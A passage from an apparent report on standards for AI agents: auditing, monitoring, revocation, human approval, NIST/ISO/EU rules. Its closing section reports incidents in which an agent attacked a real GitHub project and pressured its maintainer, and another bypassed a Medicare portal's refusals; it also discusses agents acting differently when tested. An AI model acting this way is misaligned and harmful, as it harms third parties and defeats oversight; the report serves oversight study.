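Thomas Fossati replied the next morning that there seemed to be "quite a lot of overlap with WIMSE, OAUTH, SCITT, RATS", which he called "both good and bad", and suggested alerting those groups. Birkholz (2026) sent the proposed charter to the RATS list within hours, and the other three groups received it too. Kühlewind and Birkholz told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on its work on authorization and delegation.

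The groups' replies were more about the boundaries of the work. Brooks (2026), on the SCITT list, asked how users, agents and services would prove their identity. Kühlewind answered that AUDIT would rely on other groups for identifiers. Fossati had asked whether AUDIT would define new identity primitives, and Kühlewind replied "clearly no" and added a sentence to the charter to make this clear.

Sweeney (2026), who is building a system for delegating credentials to agents, pointed out that many shops have no OAuth server and recognize a customer only by a login cookie. Sweeney wanted a form of receipt that would work for these shops, and guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies or passwords for software. Kühlewind (2026) replied that putting delegation chains together was out of scope, but that the auditing architecture should also work with systems other than OAuth.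 A restaurant with a basic website could therefore record a booking in AUDIT's format, but it would need another standard to show how the diner's permission had reached it.

The BoF request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), acknowledged the overlap, listing the same four groups plus Web Bot Auth and the group that maintains HTTP. The only entirely new item was a data model for the records. The rest were profiles (rules for using RATS and SCITT in this setting) and extensions to HTTP and possibly OAuth.

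This was mostly a division of labour, since the proponents wanted to reuse the other groups' work, but protocol extensions were an exception. Agentproto's proponents planned to send gaps in a protocol to the group that owns it, whereas AUDIT's draft charter gave the new group the task of writing extensions to HTTP and OAuth. Kühlewind's answers on identity left open who should write such extensions. The architecture might also extend Trace Context, a W3C standard for following a request through several systems, which would require coordination with the W3C.

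The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's history gives no reason. Overlap may have contributed. The timing was also poor, because the proponents had filed the request four days after submitting the draft and the Vienna meeting had three other BoFs on agents.

AUDIT got its session at the November IETF meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Jonathan Rosenberg was to present the case for ordinary users, and Warren Kumari the case for companies that let agents set up cloud services. The list of related work now included agentproto and vCon, a format for recording conversations. It no longer included WIMSE, even though the May architecture treats every AI agent as a WIMSE workload.

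The chairs had ten minutes for the usual BoF questions, and the area director had five for the next steps. The meeting minutes, the answers and the area director's decision do not seem to be public yet. The IETF does not appear to have chartered the group by early December, but chartering it by then would have been unusually fast, since DAWN's charter took three months.

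## Operating agents: monitoring, revocation and human approval

Audit records help people work out what an agent did once it has finished. While the agent is running, its operator needs to see what it is doing, limit how fast and how far it can act, revoke its permissions, and bring in a person when a decision is too important to leave to the agent. Standards for these controls are less advanced than those for identity or discovery. Most of the IETF work consists of individual drafts, which the IETF has not endorsed.

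### Seeing and limiting what an agent does

Many companies already monitor software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It can record an agent's run as a tree, in which each call to a model or tool is a branch with its timing and any errors. An engineer at assistant.example could see from the tree that a subagent had called the restaurant's booking service 40 times in a minute.

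Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, points out that OpenTelemetry has no way to mark a step as suspended pending a person's approval. OpenTelemetry also records what an agent did but not why. A companion draft, *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), would require agents to expose their reasoning and confidence scores. This could help an engineer spot a misunderstanding, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached a decision. Both drafts are about agents that manage networks, though most of the problems also affect a booking agent.

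Companies limit agents with guardrails, which are automatic checks on an agent's inputs and outputs. Wu notes that these usually check one message or action at a time. If an agent made three reservations to keep its options open, the guardrails would therefore allow each one, because the problem is visible only when the reservations are counted together.

Fixed permissions have a similar weakness, because permissions broad enough for an unusual job are too broad for a simple one. Ma and colleagues want operators to be able to tighten permissions during a task, for example by letting an agent read settings but no longer change them. Wu also describes a Microsoft toolkit that gives each agent a trust score, which rises as the agent follows the rules and drops quickly when it breaks one. Another draft in the IETF archive similarly proposes tightening control immediately after a failure and relaxing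 it slowly after repeated success. An agent could still earn a good score on easy jobs and then fail at a hard one.

### Revoking the booking agent halfway through

Suppose the diner's flight is cancelled while the agent is making the reservation, so the diner withdraws its permission:

| Time | Event | State of the permission |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | The diner approves a booking with a deposit of up to $40, and the agent creates a subagent | Valid |
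| 6:01 | The restaurant's authorization server gives the subagent a token that lasts ten minutes | Valid |
| 6:02 | The diner withdraws permission | assistant.example cancels the agent's token, but the subagent keeps running |
| 6:03 | The subagent makes the reservation | The restaurant's token still works |
| 6:04 | The booking service asks a payment company for the deposit | The payment company sees a normal request from the restaurant |
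| 6:11 | The restaurant's token expires | The subagent can do nothing more there, but the reservation and deposit stand |

OAuth's token exchange doesn't tie a new token to the one it came from, so cancelling the first leaves the second valid. The booking service couldn't solve this by checking every token with its authorization server before acting, because that server belongs to the restaurant and has no information about the diner's decision.

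Short-lived credentials limit the delay, but their lifetimes can add up. Suppose the signed grant that the subagent takes to the restaurant lasts five minutes, the restaurant's token lasts ten, and the transaction token used inside the booking service lasts one. If the diner withdraws permission just after the subagent gets its grant, and each program exchanges its credential just before it expires, the permission stays usable for up to 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 minutes. The restaurant could reduce this to five minutes by making every later credential expire with the grant, but then a booking that waits overnight for the manager's approval would need a new grant in the morning.

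A faster method is to notify every service that received permission. The OpenID Foundation's system for sharing security alerts could carry the message. But assistant.example would need a list of those services, and the restaurant would have to accept alerts from assistant.example. If the booking service had passed part of the job to a third company, the list might be incomplete.

Even an instant alert at 6:05 would come too late to prevent the booking. Somebody would have to cancel it, and the agent couldn't, because the diner had only let it make reservations and had now withdrawn that permission. It would usually be better to pause the agent, find out what it has done, undo what can be undone and revoke its permission last. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the operator should revoke first and have a person undo what the agent did.

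### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

According to Wu, operators mostly stop agents with tools designed for other software. They end the program, revoke its key, suspend its account or block its network connection. If assistant.example had ended the subagent at 6:02, it would have prevented the booking. If it had done so a minute later, it might not have known whether the booking had gone through, because ending a program this way doesn't save its state.

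Some software for building agents has gentler controls. LangGraph can pause an agent until it receives guidance, but developers have to build this into the program, and an outside supervisor has no standard way to trigger it. Microsoft's toolkit has a kill switch, but Wu says nobody has shown that it works across agent frameworks.

Ma and colleagues would require both a hard stop and a pause that preserves the agent's state. The signal for either must work independently of the agent's model, since an agent stuck in a loop may never act on a message telling it to stop. The supervisor must also be able to reverse a single step, a whole task or a series of related tasks.

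Reversing an agent's action is often possible on network equipment, where an operator can restore a router's previous settings. It is harder with a booking, where cancelling may cost a fee, and impossible with an email that someone has already read. Ma and colleagues also leave the choice of protocol for later, so two companies could meet every requirement in the draft and still have no way to stop each other's agents.

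### Asking a person to decide

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, proposed a protocol for people to confirm an agent's decisions. Their draft expired in April 2026, although Rosenberg and Jennings still include confirmation in their framework. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, gives the job of calling in a person to a controller outside the agent. Suppose the restaurant asks for a $60 deposit, but the diner set a limit of $40:

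1. The controller suspends the session. The agent may still read information, but it can't change anything.
2. The controller sends the diner a request with the relevant details. If the diner can't be reached, it tries the next person on a list drawn up in advance.
3. That person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent, postpone the decision or end the task. A sixth option combines approval with a payment.
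4. If nobody answers in time, the controller follows a preset rule. When the question is whether the agent may use someone's personal data, no answer always counts as a refusal.

Sato also tries to detect prompt fatigue in the people who approve requests. The controller calculates a "human readiness score" from five measures, each between 0 and 1:

```
score = 0.25 × response time
      + 0.20 × variety of decisions
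      + 0.20 × explanations supplied
      + 0.20 × time left in session
      + 0.15 × signs of emotional state
```

A higher value on each measure means the person seems more fit to decide. If the score falls below 0.40 and the person shows other signs of fatigue, the controller blocks further approvals. In Sato's example, a purchasing manager's response time drops from 45 seconds to under 3 after 40 approvals, and the controller imposes a 30-minute break.

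The default weights are lenient. Someone who approves everything within three seconds early in a session scores zero on the first two measures. If they supply every explanation, perhaps by pasting the same sentence, and show no signs of stress, they still score 0.55 overall, well above the blocking threshold and just high enough to avoid a warning in the log. Sato also forbids the controller from showing people their own scores, a rule that could be hard to justify to employees whose mood the controller is tracking.

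Anyone who can trigger a request for human review can also delay the work, so Sato requires a cap on how often an agent may ask for review. Sato's claim that an agent "cannot opt out" is true only if all the agent's actions pass through the controller. The draft also doesn't fully specify how a pause would spread to another organization, so the controller at assistant.example could suspend the subagent but would have no standard way to suspend the restaurant's part of the booking.

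Sato is the draft's only author and works for MyAuberge, a company whose hotel booking system appears in one of the examples. The "Standards Track" label on the first page reflects Sato's own aim for the draft. The IETF status page for the previous version lists it as an individual draft with no route to publication. The June version expires on 30 December 2026 unless Sato renews it, and it relies on at least four of Sato's other drafts. It also spells out the abbreviation for its controller in two ways, which suggests it has had little editing.

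### Approving changes to live network equipment

Howard (2026), in *VIRP*, covers agents that work on routers, firewalls and other network equipment. The name stands for Verified Infrastructure Response Protocol. The agent has no device passwords and sends every request through a separate program called an O-Node, which sorts actions into four levels:

- Green actions can run immediately.
- Yellow actions need a person's acknowledgement.
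- Red actions need a signed approval that covers one exact command on one device and expires after a set time.
- Black actions are always refused.

An internet provider might use green for reading a router's status, yellow for restarting a connection, red for changing how traffic is routed and black for erasing the router's settings. If the O-Node doesn't recognize a command, it treats the command as red and refuses it by default. After each change, it reads the device again and compares the result with what the agent said would happen.

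The red level is stricter than an ordinary confirmation button because the approval no longer applies if the agent changes the command. But the O-Node's records prove only that it received a certain answer from a device, which could be faulty or compromised.

Howard, who works for a small company called Third Level IT, is also a sole author. The August version withdraws two claims from earlier versions, which described a type of digital signature that the software didn't have and said that two tools had verified the protocol when only one had. Howard deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who relied on the earlier text would have repeated false claims about the protocol's security. In a test on 35 simulated routers, the system raised no false alarms, but nobody fed it forged data.

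An individual draft can still get expert attention. Adrian Farrel, who organized the CATALIST meeting, reviewed an earlier version of VIRP. His review led to a formal analysis with Usama Sardar, who had argued for security at that meeting. Their involvement doesn't mean the IETF has approved the draft.

### Controls at a gateway

A single gateway could count an agent's requests, slow them down, hold one until a person approves it, or reject an agent whose permission has been withdrawn. A gateway at the restaurant that received an alert at 6:02 could have blocked the reservation at 6:03. Wu suggests using gateways to collect logs from agents that manage networks.

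In July, six of the 18 entries on the IETF page for DMSC, the proposed group on agent collaboration, had "gateway" in their titles. They covered subjects such as requirements, directories and deployment, but all six were individual drafts. A gateway can block a message to the restaurant, but it can't stop the agent from working or from using another connection.

### Agents that run telecom networks

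Telecom companies also want agents to run their networks. An agent might detect that a mobile mast is overloaded and move some of its traffic elsewhere. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards work on this. 3GPP's 6G studies treat agents as a built-in part of the network that interprets what users want and coordinates services. ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, has the most developed specification for how such agents should communicate, though it doesn't yet fix the exact message format.

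An ITU focus group on AI-native networks divides an agent's work into perception, reasoning, decision and coordination. It also wants a person to check decisions above an adjustable level of autonomy. Focus groups prepare material for ITU standards and can't impose requirements themselves, although Ameur and colleagues describe this check as mandatory.

Human approval is also too slow for some of these decisions. The O-RAN Alliance, which develops specifications for radio networks, defines one type of control program that responds within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Operators have to set limits for such a program in advance and rely on an automatic stop.

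The telecom work and the IETF's overlap in the management of network equipment. Many operators configure routers using YANG, an IETF language for describing a device's settings. *Rethinking YANG-based Service and Network Management in the Era of Agentic AI* (Ma and Wu, 2026) looks for gaps that appear when agents generate and use YANG data. Ma and colleagues propose letting an operator limit an agent to particular YANG settings. Two more drafts, *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (Lopez, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), explore using these industry protocols for the same job. Their authors come mostly from Huawei and European telecom companies.

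3GPP also shares a problem with the IETF's WIMSE and OAuth groups, because it has not yet specified how to identify short-lived copies of an agent or tie tokens to them. The bodies often use different words for roughly the same function:

| Function | IETF drafts | Telecom bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Discovery | Registration in the network's directory of functions (3GPP) |
| Bringing in a person | Escalation, approval | Human-in-the-loop validation above an autonomy threshold (ITU) |
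| Enforcing limits | Agent management plane, controller, O-Node, gateway | Supervisory trust framework (ITU) |
| Fixing faults without a person | Autonomous operation | Zero-touch management, closed loop (ETSI) |

Even "agent" is ambiguous. In older network management standards, it means a simple program on a device that answers questions from a central manager.

### Who is responsible for operations

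Of the different kinds of agents, those that manage networks have the most plausible home for standards work, in the IETF's operations area. The file names of the drafts by Wu and by Ma and colleagues indicate that they are intended for the area's general working group, but in July the draft by Ma and colleagues was still an individual draft. Wu lists tasks for an "Agent Observability, Intervention and Control group", which doesn't appear to exist. The area's network management group had five priorities in November 2025, including incident management and knowledge graphs, but the IETF minutes don't mention AI agents among them.

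Parts of this work overlap with that of other bodies. Wu cites a draft guide from TM Forum, a telecom industry association. The guide, *Intervention and Control for Agentic Operation*, seems to address the same problem under almost the same name. Wu also proposes extending OpenTelemetry's protocol, and under the IETF's rules on outside technology, a working group would need an arrangement with the project that maintains it.

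No comparable group covers booking agents and other consumer agents. The OAuth group and the OpenID Foundation can handle tokens and alerts, and agentproto might cover confirmation and cancelling tasks if the IETF charters it. But no group has clearly taken on all the steps the diner needed at 6:02: telling another company to pause, finding out what it has already done, reversing the booking and confirming that the agent's permission has ended.

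## Rules for agent behaviour: NIST, ISO/IEC, the ITU and the European Union

A booking agent can have a valid identity, narrow permissions and a working stop button, and still hold tables at three restaurants when its user needs only one. Agentproto's proponents left this kind of behaviour out of their draft charter, and the IETF's groups on discovery, identity and permission don't cover it either. The bodies that come closest to covering it mostly write guidance for companies rather than message formats.

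### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical guidance but has little power to compel anyone to follow them. Two of its centres work on agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studies the security of advanced AI, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) shows companies how to put security standards into practice. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so NIST's recent documents use that term and CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

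The work began on 8 January 2026, when CAISI asked the public how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside the risks that agents share with other software and concentrated on three that come from the AI model inside:

- Attackers may feed the model hostile data, either during training or later through prompt injection.
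- Someone may have deliberately built a backdoor into the model.
- A model that nobody has tampered with may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example by pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

NIST's request includes models that nobody has tampered with, so it covers agents' own behaviour, but only where that behaviour damages security. For example, the diner's agent would damage the integrity of the restaurant's records if it deleted a stranger's reservation to free a table. The request would not obviously cover an agent that steered the diner towards restaurants that pay its maker a commission, because every system involved would remain secure.

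NIST asked how well companies can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and how they manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't using it, such as the restaurant's manager. It also asked what a model's developer should tell the companies that build agents on it.

CAISI launched the wider initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three priorities: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings and look for gaps to produce "voluntary guidelines" for the industry's own standards work. The National Science Foundation will invest in the security of open-source projects. NIST will also develop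 security evaluations to guide protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

Consumer comparison could affect behaviour more directly than any other part of the plan. If NIST published how often each assistant followed hidden instructions on a web page, companies would have a reason to improve them, even without a rule. But the initiative also aims to speed up adoption and cement "U.S. dominance" in the technology, so it is unlikely to produce strict requirements for US companies.

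### What the respondents wanted

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is slowing adoption. Respondents also thought that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help with sharing information and promote standards.

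*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of the responses, found that the most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than write a new set of rules. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, all asked for this. Companies that already follow those frameworks would prefer it because they would not have to build a second compliance programme. It would also let NIST publish sooner. The drawback is that NIST wrote the existing frameworks largely for systems whose behaviour developers can specify in advance.

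The think tank Center for a New American Security explained this difficulty in its response, *Agent Security RFI*. Ordinary software carries out predefined instructions, while an agent interprets what it reads and chooses its own actions. An organization that uses an agent therefore has to trust the agent's judgement as well as its execution, and the think tank found no mature framework for doing so.

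### From the concept paper to ten tenets

In February, the NCCoE took up the narrower question of how companies could apply existing identity and permission standards to agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed demonstrating this with products already on the market. The NCCoE also asked how to apply least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), the paper covered agents inside companies and left out external agents from untrusted sources. To the restaurant, the diner's agent is one of these external agents.

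Biometric Update reported from FIDO's 2026 conference that about 650 people and organizations had responded by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told the conference that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project. One early result was a decision to look at consumer uses as well as corporate ones, which could bring the diner's agent back into scope.

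On 27 August NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on these responses. It warns against five habits: giving agents a user's password, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a person's own computer account, and asking people for approval too often. Most of its remedies are existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

NIST also acknowledges in the post that permissions can't fully control an agent's behaviour. An agent with broad access may take an unexpected route to its goal and delete a whole dataset. An agent with strictly limited access may still gain more by exploiting a software flaw or using credentials that someone forgot to remove. NIST therefore recommends running local agents inside hardened software or a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can access. One reader commented that permissions control what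 an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. A sandbox doesn't solve that problem, because the diner's agent could still hold three tables from inside it.

NIST compares prompt fatigue in human approval to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one just to make them stop. MCP's elicitation feature, which lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information during a task, helps keep the agent on course but could also be used to obtain a password. The post suggests letting people approve a "flight plan" for the whole task in advance, and concedes that there may be no standard for when an agent should ask.

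*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles for companies and consumers. Under these principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

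One tenet that matters particularly for behaviour separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. Ordinary code decides on access, and it gives the same answer every time. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page tricks the diner's agent into trying to cancel somebody else's booking. The code will still block the cancellation if the diner's permission covers only new reservations. This protects the restaurant only from actions that the diner never authorized.

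The final product is meant to be a practice guide with working examples from the NCCoE's laboratory. The centre has also released a summary of the comments on the concept paper. In November, however, the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential" and invited comments on whether a demonstration was the right approach.

### Guidance for agents that go beyond their task

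NIST comes closer to addressing agent behaviour in its work on incidents. In May, more than 400 people attended a workshop on what to do when an AI system is attacked or causes harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November and included "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" among the causes of harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will update its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and is considering a separate part for harm that involves no security breach. The case of the three held tables might belong there, although NIST probably has more serious failures in mind.

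NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. They apply when an agent acts without instruction and undermines the limits its operator set, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, check that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. The practices deal directly with an agent's behaviour, even when no attacker caused it. But they cover training and evaluation by the developer, not assistants already in public use, and they mostly concern how people should respond after something has gone wrong.

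All of this is voluntary, although that may change in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early because NIST's standards could later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. For instance, a government department could buy only agents that follow the ten tenets, so a supplier would have to comply or lose the contract even if Congress passed no law.

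### ISO/IEC and the ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. The organization must adopt a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organization meets these requirements. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), gives guidance on managing AI risks but sets no requirements for certification. Both standards are voluntary and already in use.

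Neither standard is about agents. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in October that ISO's AI standards to date do not focus on agents, though much of its work is directly relevant to them. If assistant.example obtained a 42001 certificate, the auditor would have checked that the company assesses the harm its product may cause and acts on problems. Restaurants could reasonably expect the company to investigate a complaint about held tables, but the certificate would not mean that its agent never holds them.

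The ITU has gone further and started to develop standards specifically for agents, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has done the same. ITU standards are recommendations, which take effect only when governments or companies adopt them. Its agent standards are most likely to matter first in telecommunications, where the ITU has long experience and a focus group has already considered how agents should run networks.

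The history of internet protocols gives some reason to doubt that formal bodies can keep up. In the 1980s ISO and the ITU's predecessor developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's basic protocols. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer companies supported it. But national delegations spent years negotiating complete specifications before working versions existed, and their compromises made the result very complicated. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the committees were using internet email to coordinate their work on OSI, which was meant to replace the internet's protocols.

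The comparison with OSI fits agent protocols better than agent behaviour. OSI lost to a working alternative that was rapidly gaining users, whereas a slow committee writing rules for agent behaviour has no widely used standard to compete with. Some of the OSI work also lasted, including X.509, the format of the digital certificates that protect websites and that SPIFFE can issue to agents.

### Standards for the EU AI Act

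The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Most of its requirements depend on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. An agent that books restaurant tables is not normally high-risk, but if it telephones the restaurant, its provider must make sure that the person who answers knows they are speaking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

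The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing in a joint committee. Companies don't have to use the standards, but once the EU has formally listed one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A listed standard therefore has more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001 has on its own.

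The standards are late. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the first draft standard, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. A month later the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements until supporting standards or guidance were ready, with final dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

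A separate part of the Act covers the models that agents run on. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the risk that people lose control of a model. These rules address behaviour more directly than the high-risk standards do, but they are aimed at large-scale harm and would not cover a few thousand restaurant tables left empty.

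### The White House accord

In September 2026 several US companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories could move faster than any of the formal bodies because only they have to agree, but the accord covers fewer organizations. For example, a start-up that builds a booking agent on a signatory's model has made no commitment under it.

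| Source of rules | Position on agents by December 2026 | Force | What it would mean for the diner's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Identity tenets and incident practices; practice guide still to come | Voluntary, but contracts could require it | Traceable identity, small and temporary permissions, protected records |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | General AI management and risk standards, none specific to agents | Voluntary; auditors can certify ISO/IEC 42001 | Its maker should have a process for finding and correcting harm |
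| ITU | Agent-specific work has started | Voluntary unless governments adopt it | Too early to say |
| EU AI Act | Covers agents as AI systems; supporting standards late | Binding law, with optional standards | Disclosure when it speaks to a person |
| White House accord | Commitments by several US companies, signed in September 2026 | Voluntary | At most, commitments by the developer of its model, if that company signed |

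None of these would tell the agent's maker how many tables it may hold.

### Why behaviour is hard to test

A message format can have a conformance test. A2A, for example, specifies what an agent card must contain, so a tester can remove a required field and check that other software rejects the card. The result should be the same in every laboratory and on every attempt, and the test remains valid until the specification changes.

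If a standard said that an agent must not reserve more tables than its user needs, a tester would first have to decide what "needs" means. Someone waiting to hear whether two friends can come may have a good reason to hold a table for four and a table for six. The test result also depends on the wording of the request, the tools available and whatever the agent has just read. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may book one table in one test and three in the next.

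Testers can deal with randomness by repeating the test, but this gets expensive. If an agent passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

After 300 trials without a failure, the agent might still fail up to 1% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that makes a million bookings a year could get 10,000 wrong. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that result would hold only for situations like those in the test, and an attacker who writes hidden instructions will look for situations that the tester missed. When the developer releases a new model, the old result no longer applies.

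An agent may also behave better in a test than it would with real customers if it detects that it is being tested. Model outputs sometimes mention the test. If a new release held fewer tables than the old one but mentioned the test more often, the tester couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last in real use. Agent cards don't have this problem, because their fields are the same whether or not anyone is checking them.

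Asking the model how it would behave can't replace a test, because the model might answer that holding three tables is unfair and then hold them anyway.

### What a minimum standard could do

These difficulties rule out a certificate that an agent will always behave well, but some standards are still possible. Food inspectors check the refrigerator temperature, the cleanliness of the kitchen and the records rather than tasting every dish, because failures in these areas make illness more likely. ISO/IEC 42001 works in a similar way. A standard for agents could be more specific and require developers to run a fixed set of tests before each release, publish the failure rates, investigate complaints and keep someone on duty who can stop the agent.

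Such a standard would at least exclude companies that do no testing. It would also let buyers compare two agents tested under the same conditions, even if the results didn't predict exactly how either agent would behave at a particular restaurant. Developers could train their models to pass known tests, so part of the test set should be secret. In July, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on data withheld from their developers, according to ExecutiveGov.

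The comparison with kitchens is limited because inspectors know which temperatures keep food safe, but nobody has an equally reliable list of practices that make a model behave well. A company could follow every step of a process standard and still release an agent that misleads its users, and the certificate might make customers less careful. Process standards are therefore more convincing when they require measured results as well as paperwork.

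Sometimes ordinary code can enforce a rule about behaviour. The program around the diner's model could block it from holding more than one table for the same evening unless the diner asked for more. A tester could check that limit almost as easily as a message format, without predicting anything about the model. But the limit would work only within one assistant. To stop someone from using two assistants to hold two tables, restaurants would have to share information about their customers, which would raise privacy problems. Many would probably prefer to charge for missed bookings, which makes holding three tables expensive whichever software reserved them.

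## Whether one body could cover agent safety

Two incidents in 2026 are test cases for what each kind of standard could have done once an agent misbehaved. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed parts of an Australian Medicare website without permission. In July, a model that a UK government institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

### The test at the AI Security Institute

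The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models to find out what they could do if misused. In July, it gave agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of the 43 it took part in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

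In the most serious case, Mythos 5 first failed to solve the exercise by the intended route. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then mistakenly identified a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as part of the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to the project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but concluded that the agent had come close to succeeding in several cases and that only human vigilance had stopped it.

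The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. It had also made mistakes setting up the task, so in some runs the agent believed that no permitted solution existed. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

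In October AISI and Anthropic each published a study in which they replayed parts of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Sweta Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that the figure fell to 13% when a warning that the model might harm real people was added to its notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when given clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

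AISI's result was worse, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The two teams may have given their warnings at different points or in different words. When AISI asked the model directly whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, but attacked anyway when AISI let it continue.

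### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals without an account or password.

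According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government was angrier about how it found out about the incident than about the impact.

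OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

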